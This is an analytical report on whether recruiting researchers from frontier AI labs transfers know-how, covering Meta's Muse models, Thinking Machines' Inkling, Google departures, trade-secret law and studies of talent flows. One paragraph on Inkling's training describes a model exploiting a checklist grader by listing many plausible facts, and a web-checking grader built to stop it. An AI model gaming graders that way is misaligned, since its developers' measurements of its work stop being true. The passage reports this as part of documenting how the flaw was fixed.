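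Meta has not published individual pay packages, so what it paid them is less certain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was trying to keep those staff, and Lucas Beyer, one of the three from Zurich, publicly denied that the three had received such bonuses. The $14.3 billion figure is firmer, but that money bought a large share of a business as well as Wang's services. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit, a total that combines salaries and chips. None of these figures shows what the know-how alone was worth to Meta.

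Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of the recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its wider AI organisation in October 2025 while it kept hiring for the new group. Gizmodo's *Meta’s First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn’t Exactly Spark Joy* mentions heavy staff turnover in passing, as one of the downsides of the overhaul.

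### Muse Spark

Meta released the new unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about nine months after announcing the unit. The day before, Epoch AI had argued that hiring and other spillovers were unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute, but it left open what would come of Meta's hiring spree.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work into one score. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) reports a score of 52 for Meta's model of that name, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Artificial Analysis concludes that Meta essentially closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts this kind of jump.

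However, Llama 4 Maverick did not reason before answering, and by 2026 anyone could read how to train a model to do so. That training would have raised Meta's score a good deal whoever did it. Chinese companies that had hired far fewer people from the frontier labs were also not far behind.

Muse Spark's performance was also uneven. It scored 80.5% on questions about images, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.4%. Several recruits had specialised in images, so the score may reflect their expertise, although Meta already employed many such specialists. On office work, Muse Spark was rated 1,427, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. If these ratings work as they do in chess, Muse Spark would win only about 19% of direct comparisons. *Life After Llama* likewise finds it strong on health and images but weak on coding and long tasks with tools.

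One of Meta's own claims comes closer to separating the effect of skill from that of chips. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its new pretraining methods need about a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick needed. The comparison is within one company, before and after the hiring, and having more chips can't explain the saving. The tenfold saving is also well above the fourfold gap that Liang Wenfeng, in 2024, guessed there was between Chinese developers and the world's leaders.

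But the recruits probably deserve only part of the credit. A year passed between the two models, during which DeepSeek, Moonshot and others published better methods. If those methods alone would have cut the compute to a third, the new team would have cut it by a further factor of about 3.3. Llama 4 may also have been unusually inefficient, in which case a competent team could have saved a lot of compute just by fixing its mistakes.

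### Meta's later models

Meta released three more versions by September. The first was nine points behind the best closed model in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The second was seven points behind in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), and the third was five behind in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), or four for a version that only Meta's partners could use.

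| Meta's model | Month in 2026 | Score | Best closed model then | A leading open-weight model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | GLM-5.3, 60 |

Scores from different months are not strictly comparable. Muse Spark 1.2, for example, scored 54 in August and 57 in the September comparison. Within each month, though, Meta was about level with Zhipu AI and Moonshot, Chinese companies with much smaller budgets. The index may overstate the Chinese models' abilities, as public tests often do, but Meta's money, chips and recruits had not given it a clear lead on this measure.

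On 12 October Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the overhaul began fourteen months earlier and that the company trained the model at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta also compared it with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that its later training had targeted and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version, did better on the untargeted tasks than its score on the targeted ones would have suggested. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model.

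That is some of the better evidence for compute as an explanation in Meta's case, because largely the same team made both models within a few months. The team may also have improved its methods between the two, so size may not account for all of the gain.

### When Meta released weights

Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model with closed weights. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy, though Zuckerberg promised to release open models later. So the hiring initially helped a closed model catch up, while open-weight developers lost Meta as a contributor for a while.

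Meta partly returned to releasing open weights in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token, under a licence that limits commercial use. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) lists it as the second open model in the Muse series, after the much smaller Glimmer. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model Meta launched in August.

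Meta therefore took about ten weeks, more than half of a four-month lag, to release the weights of a model it already had. It did some extra safety training in that time, but it plainly knew how to make the model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is also keeping Muse Wonder proprietary. Hiring a frontier team can shorten the open-weight lag only if the company wants to publish the resulting model's weights.

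### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz put in $2 billion that July, a very large sum for a company without a product but small compared with Meta's spending. The Wikipedia article *Thinking Machines Lab* lists several other former OpenAI employees among the lab's staff. The lab's advisers include Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, and Alec Radford, a former lead researcher there.

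Thinking Machines Lab has since lost much of its founding group. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went back to OpenAI in January 2026, and Andrew Tulloch left for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Lilian Weng later became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios. She said the role was taking a toll on her health, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

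Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, about 17 months after its founding and a year after the funding round. Meta was faster, but it already had data centres, engineers who had trained Llama 3 405B, and years of collected data, whereas Thinking Machines had to start from scratch. Thinking Machines also spent part of the time on Tinker, a product that lets customers adapt open-weight models to their needs.

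### What went into Inkling

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. By the usual estimate, that is

6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is slightly more than the 9.7 × 10²⁴ that the same formula gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the formula is rougher for a model that also learns from images and sound.

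Much of the recipe for Inkling came from Chinese open-weight developers. Thinking Machines Lab says that the model's arrangement of experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3. For the large weight matrices, the lab used Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot had stabilized for Kimi K2. To give Inkling a start before reinforcement learning, the lab trained it on examples generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models, though this took only a small part of the compute. Still, the former OpenAI leaders at the lab found it worthwhile to borrow from companies that supposedly lag because they lack people with that kind of experience.

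Murati's team had little choice but to rely on published designs and downloadable models. People who leave OpenAI can't take its training code, data or records of failed experiments, and the public material substituted for some of these. A similar start-up in 2022 would have had much less to build on.

Other parts of Inkling were less conventional. Raschka points out that every layer has short convolutions (small filters that mix information from neighbouring tokens), and that the model uses a learned representation of the distance between tokens instead of the standard one. The company found that this learned representation helped the model with long texts. Outsiders can't tell whether these ideas began at OpenAI or in the new team's own experiments.

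OpenAI experience, if it helped at all, likely helped with reinforcement learning. The team trained Inkling on more than 30 million attempts at tasks, in two long runs that stayed stable. Scores on reasoning tests rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled. Going from 1 million attempts to 30 million takes about five doublings, so repeating that gain would take close to a billion attempts.

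The team also describes a flaw in one automatic grader, which scored long answers against a checklist of what a good answer should include. A model could exploit this by listing many plausible facts, some of which might match the checklist. A second grader therefore searched the web to check each claim and deducted points for those that failed the check. Another developer could build this grading setup from the description.

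However, the company is hardly more open about its data than OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than usual for an American lab and found almost nothing of interest in the separate data document. The card, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4*, lists public sources, third parties and synthetic generation as the origins of the data, but gives no proportions.

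### How Inkling compared

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave Inkling 41 on the same index, three points more than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous best American open-weight model. The best closed model of the month, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 scored 51, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced within days, scored 57.

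The table shows some of the company's own comparison, which mixes its tests with scores from other sources.

| Test | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 29.7% | 40.1% | 35.9% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| Difficult software tasks | 54.3% | 62.1% | 55.4% | 80.0% | 64.6% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 63.8% | 82.7% | 64% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
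| Using many different tools | 74.1% | 77.8% | 73.2% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| Short factual questions | 43.9% | 38.1% | 57.0% | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 79.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most useful comparison. It came out three months before Inkling and used about as much pretraining compute. DeepSeek's researchers had almost no visible experience at frontier labs, yet their model did slightly better on most of these tests. If people from OpenAI brought know-how worth a several-fold increase in compute, Inkling should have been clearly ahead.

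The advantage may have gone into qualities that these tests don't measure. Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not the strongest model available and that it aimed to build a broad model for customers to adapt. Inkling uses fewer tokens, for instance, averaging 25,000 per task on the index, compared with 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43,000 for GLM-5.2. It also did about as well as the closed models on one forecasting test, after reinforcement learning on a large set of real questions with known outcomes. These are real achievements, but they don't put Thinking Machines ahead of other good open-weight developers.

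### Whether compute explains the difference

Meta scored 51 in July and Thinking Machines scored 41, so the company with more compute did better. But the released weights of Muse Spark 1.2 complicate this, because the model uses 42 billion parameters per token and Inkling uses 41 billion. They are almost the same size by the measure that matters most for the cost of training, yet Muse Spark 1.2 scored 13 points higher on the same version of the index.

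Compute could still be the reason. Meta may have trained its model on more text, done more reinforcement learning, or run many more experiments before settling on a recipe. Its announcement gives none of these amounts. If experiments made most of the difference, the result can't show whether compute or know-how was responsible.

Plenty of compute is not enough by itself, either. NVIDIA makes the chips that nearly all these companies want, and its best open model scored lower than Inkling. NVIDIA may have chosen not to spend much on that model, since it earns its money from selling chips.

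Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave Thinking Machines' second model, Inkling Small, a score of 40 two weeks after Inkling's release, although it has less than a third as many parameters as Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this result to better pretraining data and a better recipe. The smaller model was much worse at recalling facts (20.9% against 43.9% in an early version), but the team had clearly learned something important between the two runs. Its members either had not brought that knowledge from OpenAI or had not known how to apply it the first time.

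The improvement continued with a November model that activates only 17 billion parameters for each token, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). In the company's own comparison, it beat Muse Spark Open on all five coding tests for which both have scores, including 72.1% to 60.0% on one set of software tasks. Muse Spark Open was three months old by then, and Muse Wonder is stronger, but a team with much less compute had overtaken the best model whose weights Meta was willing to release. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better than both Inkling 2 Small and Muse Spark Open on most of those tests, scoring 77.0% on the same set.

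Later that month Thinking Machines released a model small enough to run on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, quotes the company's claim that the model's looped design lets it reason for longer. Such a model does not compete with frontier models, and it illustrates how much the two companies' goals differ.

### Other differences between the two companies

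Comparing Meta with Thinking Machines is a poor test of the effect of hiring researchers from rivals, because Meta changed its management, training software and data suppliers at the same time. Any of these changes could have produced Muse Spark. A new leader with money may also have stopped projects that were not working. Murati has a deciding vote on her company's board, but she did not have thousands of existing staff and several data centres to redirect towards one model.

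The recruits were not typical of frontier researchers either. They may have been unusually good, since Meta could choose whom to approach, or they may have had less reason to stay at their old labs. Axios reports that researchers move for reasons including money, access to compute and influence over what a company builds, and that some want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Researchers who expected their own lab to make the next large advance would have had a strong reason to turn Meta down, and they may have the most valuable knowledge.

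The comparison covers only two companies, so one bad decision could change its result. If Thinking Machines had delayed its first release by a few months and used the improved recipe at full size, Inkling might have looked much closer to Muse Spark.

### Individuals and teams

The timing limits how much the recruits' secrets could have helped Meta. Those who joined in the summer of 2025 knew their old employers' methods only up to then. Muse Spark came out nine months later, which is slightly longer than open-weight developers had taken to match o1-preview. So there is a good chance that other followers had found the same details themselves by the time Meta could use them in a finished model. Skill stays useful for longer, because someone who can diagnose a failing run or choose promising experiments can still do so when the methods have changed.

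Even skill may be hard to move one person at a time. Suppose that a lab's know-how has ten areas, such as data filtering or the design of graders, and that two people understand each one (the numbers are invented). A rival hires a third of these people at random. The chance that it gets neither expert in a given area is

2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

so it gains at least one expert in five or six of the ten areas. It has to fill the other four or five from papers, its own staff or new experiments. A rival that hires one person gets one area, and may find that he or she can't do much without the other nine. OpenAI credited 265 people on o1, and Meta's first ten recruits from OpenAI can't have known everything that those people knew.

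Axios similarly says that departures hurt a lab because research depends on trust, institutional knowledge and long working relationships. Teams hold some of that knowledge collectively. They learn which member's hunches to trust, for example, or that a certain warning in their software is harmless. A group of strangers from three labs has to work this out again, however talented they are.

The results fit this view fairly well. Meta's recruits needed about nine months to produce a model that was good but not leading, and 14 months to get within a few points of the frontier. Thinking Machines improved most after its people had completed a large training run together. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek had each trained several generations of models, and in July all three matched or beat Murati's team of former OpenAI staff. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the necessary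 know-how was already public and both companies just needed time to apply it.

The departures of Zoph and Metz give a little more support to the idea that teams hold the knowledge. They left six months before Inkling came out, and Thinking Machines still finished it and went on to make better models. The two may already have taught their colleagues what they knew, or other people may have been doing the critical work.

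The old employer loses its knowledge of an area only if both experts leave. If a third of its experts leave, the chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. On these assumptions, a rival can learn more than half of what a lab knows while the lab loses only about a ninth of it. The loss would be much greater if only one person understood each area, or if a whole group left together.

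## Google's departures in 2026 and the law on taking know-how along

In the summer of 2026, Google lost several of its most senior AI researchers within about two months. If a few people hold most of a lab's know-how, these departures should hurt Google's models and improve those of the labs that hired the researchers. Whether any of that know-how reaches open-weight developers depends on where researchers go and what the law lets them take.

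### Who left Google

In the same week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) describes Shazeer as a co-leader of Gemini. He had also helped invent the transformer and the modern mixture-of-experts layer, both of which Google published in 2017. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold. Two other members of the AlphaFold team, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, reportedly joined Anthropic as well.

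Every large open-weight developer already uses Shazeer's published ideas. OpenAI presumably hired him for his judgement about what to try next and for what he learned while building Gemini, most of which Google has not published. Jumper's best-known work, AlphaFold, is less relevant to the lag because it is not a language model.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years to start his own company, Discovery Loop, rather than join a rival. The Week's press digest *Google* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company had funding from Google's parent, Alphabet. Dean's three co-founders also came from Google. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the founders' earlier work. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat built the systems that Google uses to store and process data on thousands of machines, and Dean later promoted the development of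 its AI chips. Oriol Vinyals had been responsible for core technical work on Gemini. Quoc Le is known for AutoML, which automates the design of machine-learning systems.

Dean and Ghemawat had worked together for almost 30 years, so they could have taken a whole area of Google's know-how with them. But Google had decades to teach their methods to other engineers. It is also still in contact with them, since it will do research with Discovery Loop and supply some of the company's computing power.

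Alphabet's shares fell by 4% on the day of the announcement, which cut its market value by about $180 billion. That drop is not a good estimate of the value of what the four researchers knew, because Google announced at the same time that Demis Hassabis would stop managing Google DeepMind day to day, and investors were already worried about how much the company was spending on AI.

Google was still working on Gemini 4 when Dean left. Herzlich (2026), in *Google's Jeff Dean — Chief Scientist for 27 Years — Leaving*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's technology chief, would lead the work. Google has since released the model, which is among the strongest available to the public. Google could evidently finish a frontier model without these people, but it had presumably made many of the important choices about design and data before they left, and Shazeer and Vinyals may have made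 some of them. A model that Google begins in 2027 will be a better test of whether it can build one without them.

Dean's plans suggest that he doesn't think a researcher needs to be at a frontier lab to do this work. *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026) reports that in his first public talk after leaving, he said a small team with enough money can now rent the kind of computing power that only companies like Google used to have. Discovery Loop will first use automated experiments to improve its own machine-learning methods. If this works, software could learn in weeks some of what researchers now learn over years, and it would matter less who had done the experiments before. But Le admits that today's models are not very good at proposing new ideas worth testing.

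### How often researchers change labs

Nobody publishes a complete count of moves between the labs. Most estimates come from online professional profiles, which some researchers update late or not at all.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used such profiles for its 2025 report on technology workers. It found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. For every engineer who went from Anthropic to DeepMind, about 11 went the other way. The ratio could be that high even if DeepMind lost only a small share of its researchers, because Anthropic was smaller and growing quickly, so it had fewer people to lose and more jobs to fill. For example, if 33 of DeepMind's 3,000 researchers left for Anthropic in a year and three moved the other way (the numbers are invented), the ratio would be 11 to 1, but DeepMind would have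 lost only about 1% of its researchers to Anthropic.

A more recent figure is less reliable. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of departing DeepMind researchers join Anthropic, but the article's summary wrongly includes Dean among them. Even a correct percentage would not show how many people had left.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, explain their method in detail, but their data cover only 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by searching for keywords in the job titles and descriptions of about 535 million employment records, then counted moves between companies. The 10% of companies that recruited the most received 73% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010.

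The leading employers also changed more often in AI than in other kinds of work. In the United States, about 73% of the companies at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 91% for other jobs. This suggests that a company outside the leading group can attract AI talent fairly quickly, as Anthropic later did.

The study can't show how the current labs exchange researchers, because most of the labs' growth came after 2022. Its definition of AI work is so broad that JPMorgan Chase and Walmart are among the ten most central American employers. It counts only moves between companies headquartered in the same region, so it would miss a researcher who left Google for a Chinese open-weight developer.

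### How much reaches open-weight developers

Most of the best-known moves in 2026 were from one closed lab to another. These moves may increase the lag at first, because each closed lab can adopt some of the others' best methods while open-weight developers still have to work them out. Axios reports that some researchers think their skills will command high pay only for a limited time, because they expect AI to do more of their work. That belief probably helps the richest employers, which are mostly closed labs.

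Over a longer period, the same moves make a leak more likely because more people know each method. Suppose that 20 people know how to do something, and that each has a 2% chance of leaving for an open-weight developer in a given year (again, the numbers are invented). The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the knowledge spreads to 60 people at three closed labs, the chance rises to

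1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

Some researchers do take that step, as Meta's recruits and the Yao Shunyu now at Tencent did. But there is no good count of such moves, and researchers who make them may not be free to use everything they know.

### What the law lets a researcher take

In both America and Britain, people who change jobs can generally take the skill and experience they have gained, but not their employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A lab's data mixture or training code would usually qualify, but tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's ability to recognise a failing run from its loss curve, would not.

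Trade secret law applies even if an engineer memorises a secret instead of copying it. Failed experiments may also be protected. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, a trade secret can include the results of expensive research proving that a certain process will not work. But a researcher cannot forget which ideas failed at her last job, and if she never suggests any of them at the new lab, her old employer will have great difficulty proving that she used a secret.

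OpenAI, Anthropic and many of Google's researchers are in California, where the law voids most non-compete clauses, contract terms that stop people from joining a competitor. Even without such a clause, courts in some other states may bar someone from a very similar job on the grounds that the person would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, written by a trade-secret lawyer, explains that California's courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. To prove misappropriation there, the old employer has to show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not merely possessed it.

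British courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses lasting up to a year for some of its British staff, who were paid during that time. A year is three or four times as long as the recent open-weight lag, so many of the lab secrets a researcher knew would be out of date by the time they could join a rival, but the rival would still gain their skills and experience.

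### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI has brought two suits that show how difficult these rules are to enforce. It filed the first in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, Li had worked on components throughout xAI's systems. The company alleges that he uploaded confidential data to his personal storage three days before resigning to take a job at OpenAI.

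xAI also alleges that Li confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports. Li has denied wrongdoing. In September 2025 the court temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any confidential material he had, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. xAI's case against him was still open in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) also reported a possible criminal case.

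The second suit, filed in September 2025, was against OpenAI itself. xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. It accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other material, and said both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through an encrypted app. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. In her order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had described what its former employees did before they left, but not anything OpenAI did to obtain or use the files.

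xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the company's claim that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted the methods Li knew from Grok 4. If true, this would support the idea that even a leading lab has something valuable to learn from a rival's engineer. But the court never had to decide whether it was.

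Judge Lin dismissed the revised case on 15 June and did not allow xAI to revise it again. She said employers routinely ask candidates about their past work and found nothing to suggest that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* adds that, in her view, xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under federal law. xAI appealed in July. OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, which requires showing that xAI sued in bad faith.

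xAI's early success against Li also hurt its case against OpenAI. Since the court order had kept him from starting there, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge in its models.

The ruling helps labs that recruit from rivals. A lab can ask candidates to explain what they worked on, and even if it hires no one, it may learn which problems a rival considers important. That knowledge alone can be useful, as it was to DeepMind and Google after GPT-3. But a lab that asks for confidential files or methods still takes a serious legal risk.

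Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, may help clarify where the limit is. Apple accuses OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple executive, of telling Apple employees to bring prototypes and designs to their interviews. That would go well beyond asking about past work. But the case concerns consumer devices, so it won't show how a court would treat a conversation about reinforcement learning.

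### Proving that a company used a secret

If xAI's second suit had gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used xAI's secrets. Courts often infer such use from a competitor's product. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a start-up demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so quickly. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction.

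Beck Reed Riden suggests that an AI company could use the same kind of evidence, but that it would be harder to find. Labs regularly release models with new abilities, and even a model's developers may not know which part of the training produced a particular ability. Several companies worked out similar reinforcement learning methods within months of each other in 2025. Honest competitors also progress quickly, so fast progress is weak evidence of theft in this industry.

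Copied files are easier to prosecute. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers, and prosecutors accused him of taking them to build a start-up in China. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the jury had to consider more than 100 of these documents. His lawyer argued that Ding had never used them. The jury convicted him anyway, so the case doesn't show that the documents helped anyone train a model. It also doesn't apply to engineers who take only their experience with them.

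### How fast know-how leaked in other industries

Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) surveyed 100 American firms. Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished one worked within about a year. The information spread through employees who changed jobs, but also through suppliers, customers and informal conversations.

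By that standard, know-how in AI spreads quickly. An open-weight developer matched o1-preview in 8.5 months, including the time it took to train the model. The comparison is loose, though, because Mansfield relied on firms' own estimates and asked when rivals had the information rather than when they could make the product. Followers in AI may also rediscover methods that never leaked.

Patents show more directly what people carry between companies, because each one cites the earlier inventions it builds on. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) followed inventors of important semiconductor patents from job to job and found that their moves helped spread knowledge between companies in the same region. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) looked at engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. It found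 that the new employer was more likely to build on their earlier knowledge when their expertise was far from the company's own.

If the same is true of AI, Shazeer might add less to OpenAI than he would to an open-weight start-up that had never trained a frontier model. But patents record only knowledge that someone could write down and chose to disclose, so they would miss most of a lab's unpublished training methods, as well as an engineer's skill in rescuing a failing training run.

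Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested whether companies benefit from the AI expertise of the firms they recruit from. They used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified about 1.2 million AI workers by keywords. For 3,502 public American companies, they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms from which each company had hired AI workers. The average gives more weight to firms that supplied more of them. If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 10% of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 2% did, its pool would be

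0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%

They then compared the sales of companies in the same industry, allowing for differences in staff, capital and materials. A company whose AI pool was 10% larger had about 0.05% higher sales. Earlier studies of ordinary IT workers found an equivalent effect four to six times as large, but those workers made up about 2% of the workforce, compared with 0.2% for AI workers. After adjusting for this difference, Wang and colleagues put the AI effect at two to three times the IT effect.

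The benefit seemed to depend on the kind of firm the workers came from. When Wang and colleagues added a measure of how flat those firms' management was, the size of the AI pool no longer had a clear effect. They conclude that flatter organisations produce people with broader and more useful experience. But they measured flatness by dividing a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, which could not exceed 12. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels would score 8,333, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels would score 20. The measure therefore mostly reflects size, and the result may only mean that hiring from large companies helps.

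Better companies may simply recruit from better places. To check this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect whom a company can hire but shouldn't otherwise affect its sales. The results also supported the original finding, even without companies based in California, which makes it more likely that the workers brought something useful.

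The study provides little evidence about how long know-how keeps a frontier lab ahead of its followers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their sales are not in the data, and neither are those of DeepSeek or Moonshot. The study also uses sales as its outcome, which a bank or retailer can raise by using AI well without training a large model. To estimate how much know-how contributes to the best models, researchers need to compare the models themselves and separate each developer's skill from the compute it used.

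## Measuring private advantage across 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) of MIT used test scores and compute estimates for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, from methods the whole field shares, and from something particular to each developer. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, which fits with Cottier's ranking of compute as the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. But that figure is a poor guide to what separates OpenAI from a follower a few months behind. They also find large private advantages, mostly in small models.

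### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Mertens and colleagues adjusted them so that random guessing would score zero, and then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's adjusted score, so the left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. β₀ is a constant, c is the training compute, and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period of nine to twelve months, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. ν is the same for all models from one developer, and is the "secret sauce" of the title. ε is the remainder for each individual model.

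The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would rise to 69%, and one that scored 80% would rise to 90%.

A developer's effect is easier to understand as a compute factor, meaning how many times more compute a reference developer would need to reach the same score. The reference group here is small developers outside the ten that the study names. The conversion is

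compute factor = 10^(ν / β)

DeepSeek's ν is 0.282. Dividing that by 0.789 gives 0.357, so the factor is 10^0.357, or about 2.3. Microsoft's ν is 1.407, which gives 10^1.78, or about 60. The table also gives rough 95% ranges, calculated from the published standard errors as if β were known exactly.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1.412 | 61 | 40 to 90 |
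| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60 | 40 to 100 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The two companies at the top, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have never had the best model in the world, but both have put a lot of work into small models. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and NVIDIA made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such "teacher models" as part of a developer's private advantage. Some of the 60-fold factor therefore comes from compute that went into the teacher, so the factor doesn't show that Microsoft knew something about training that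 OpenAI did not.

The estimates are almost useless for the labs that matter most to the lag. OpenAI could be anywhere from one-fifth as efficient as a small developer to 550 times as efficient. The study's rule for choosing its ten named developers implies that the data include at most three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

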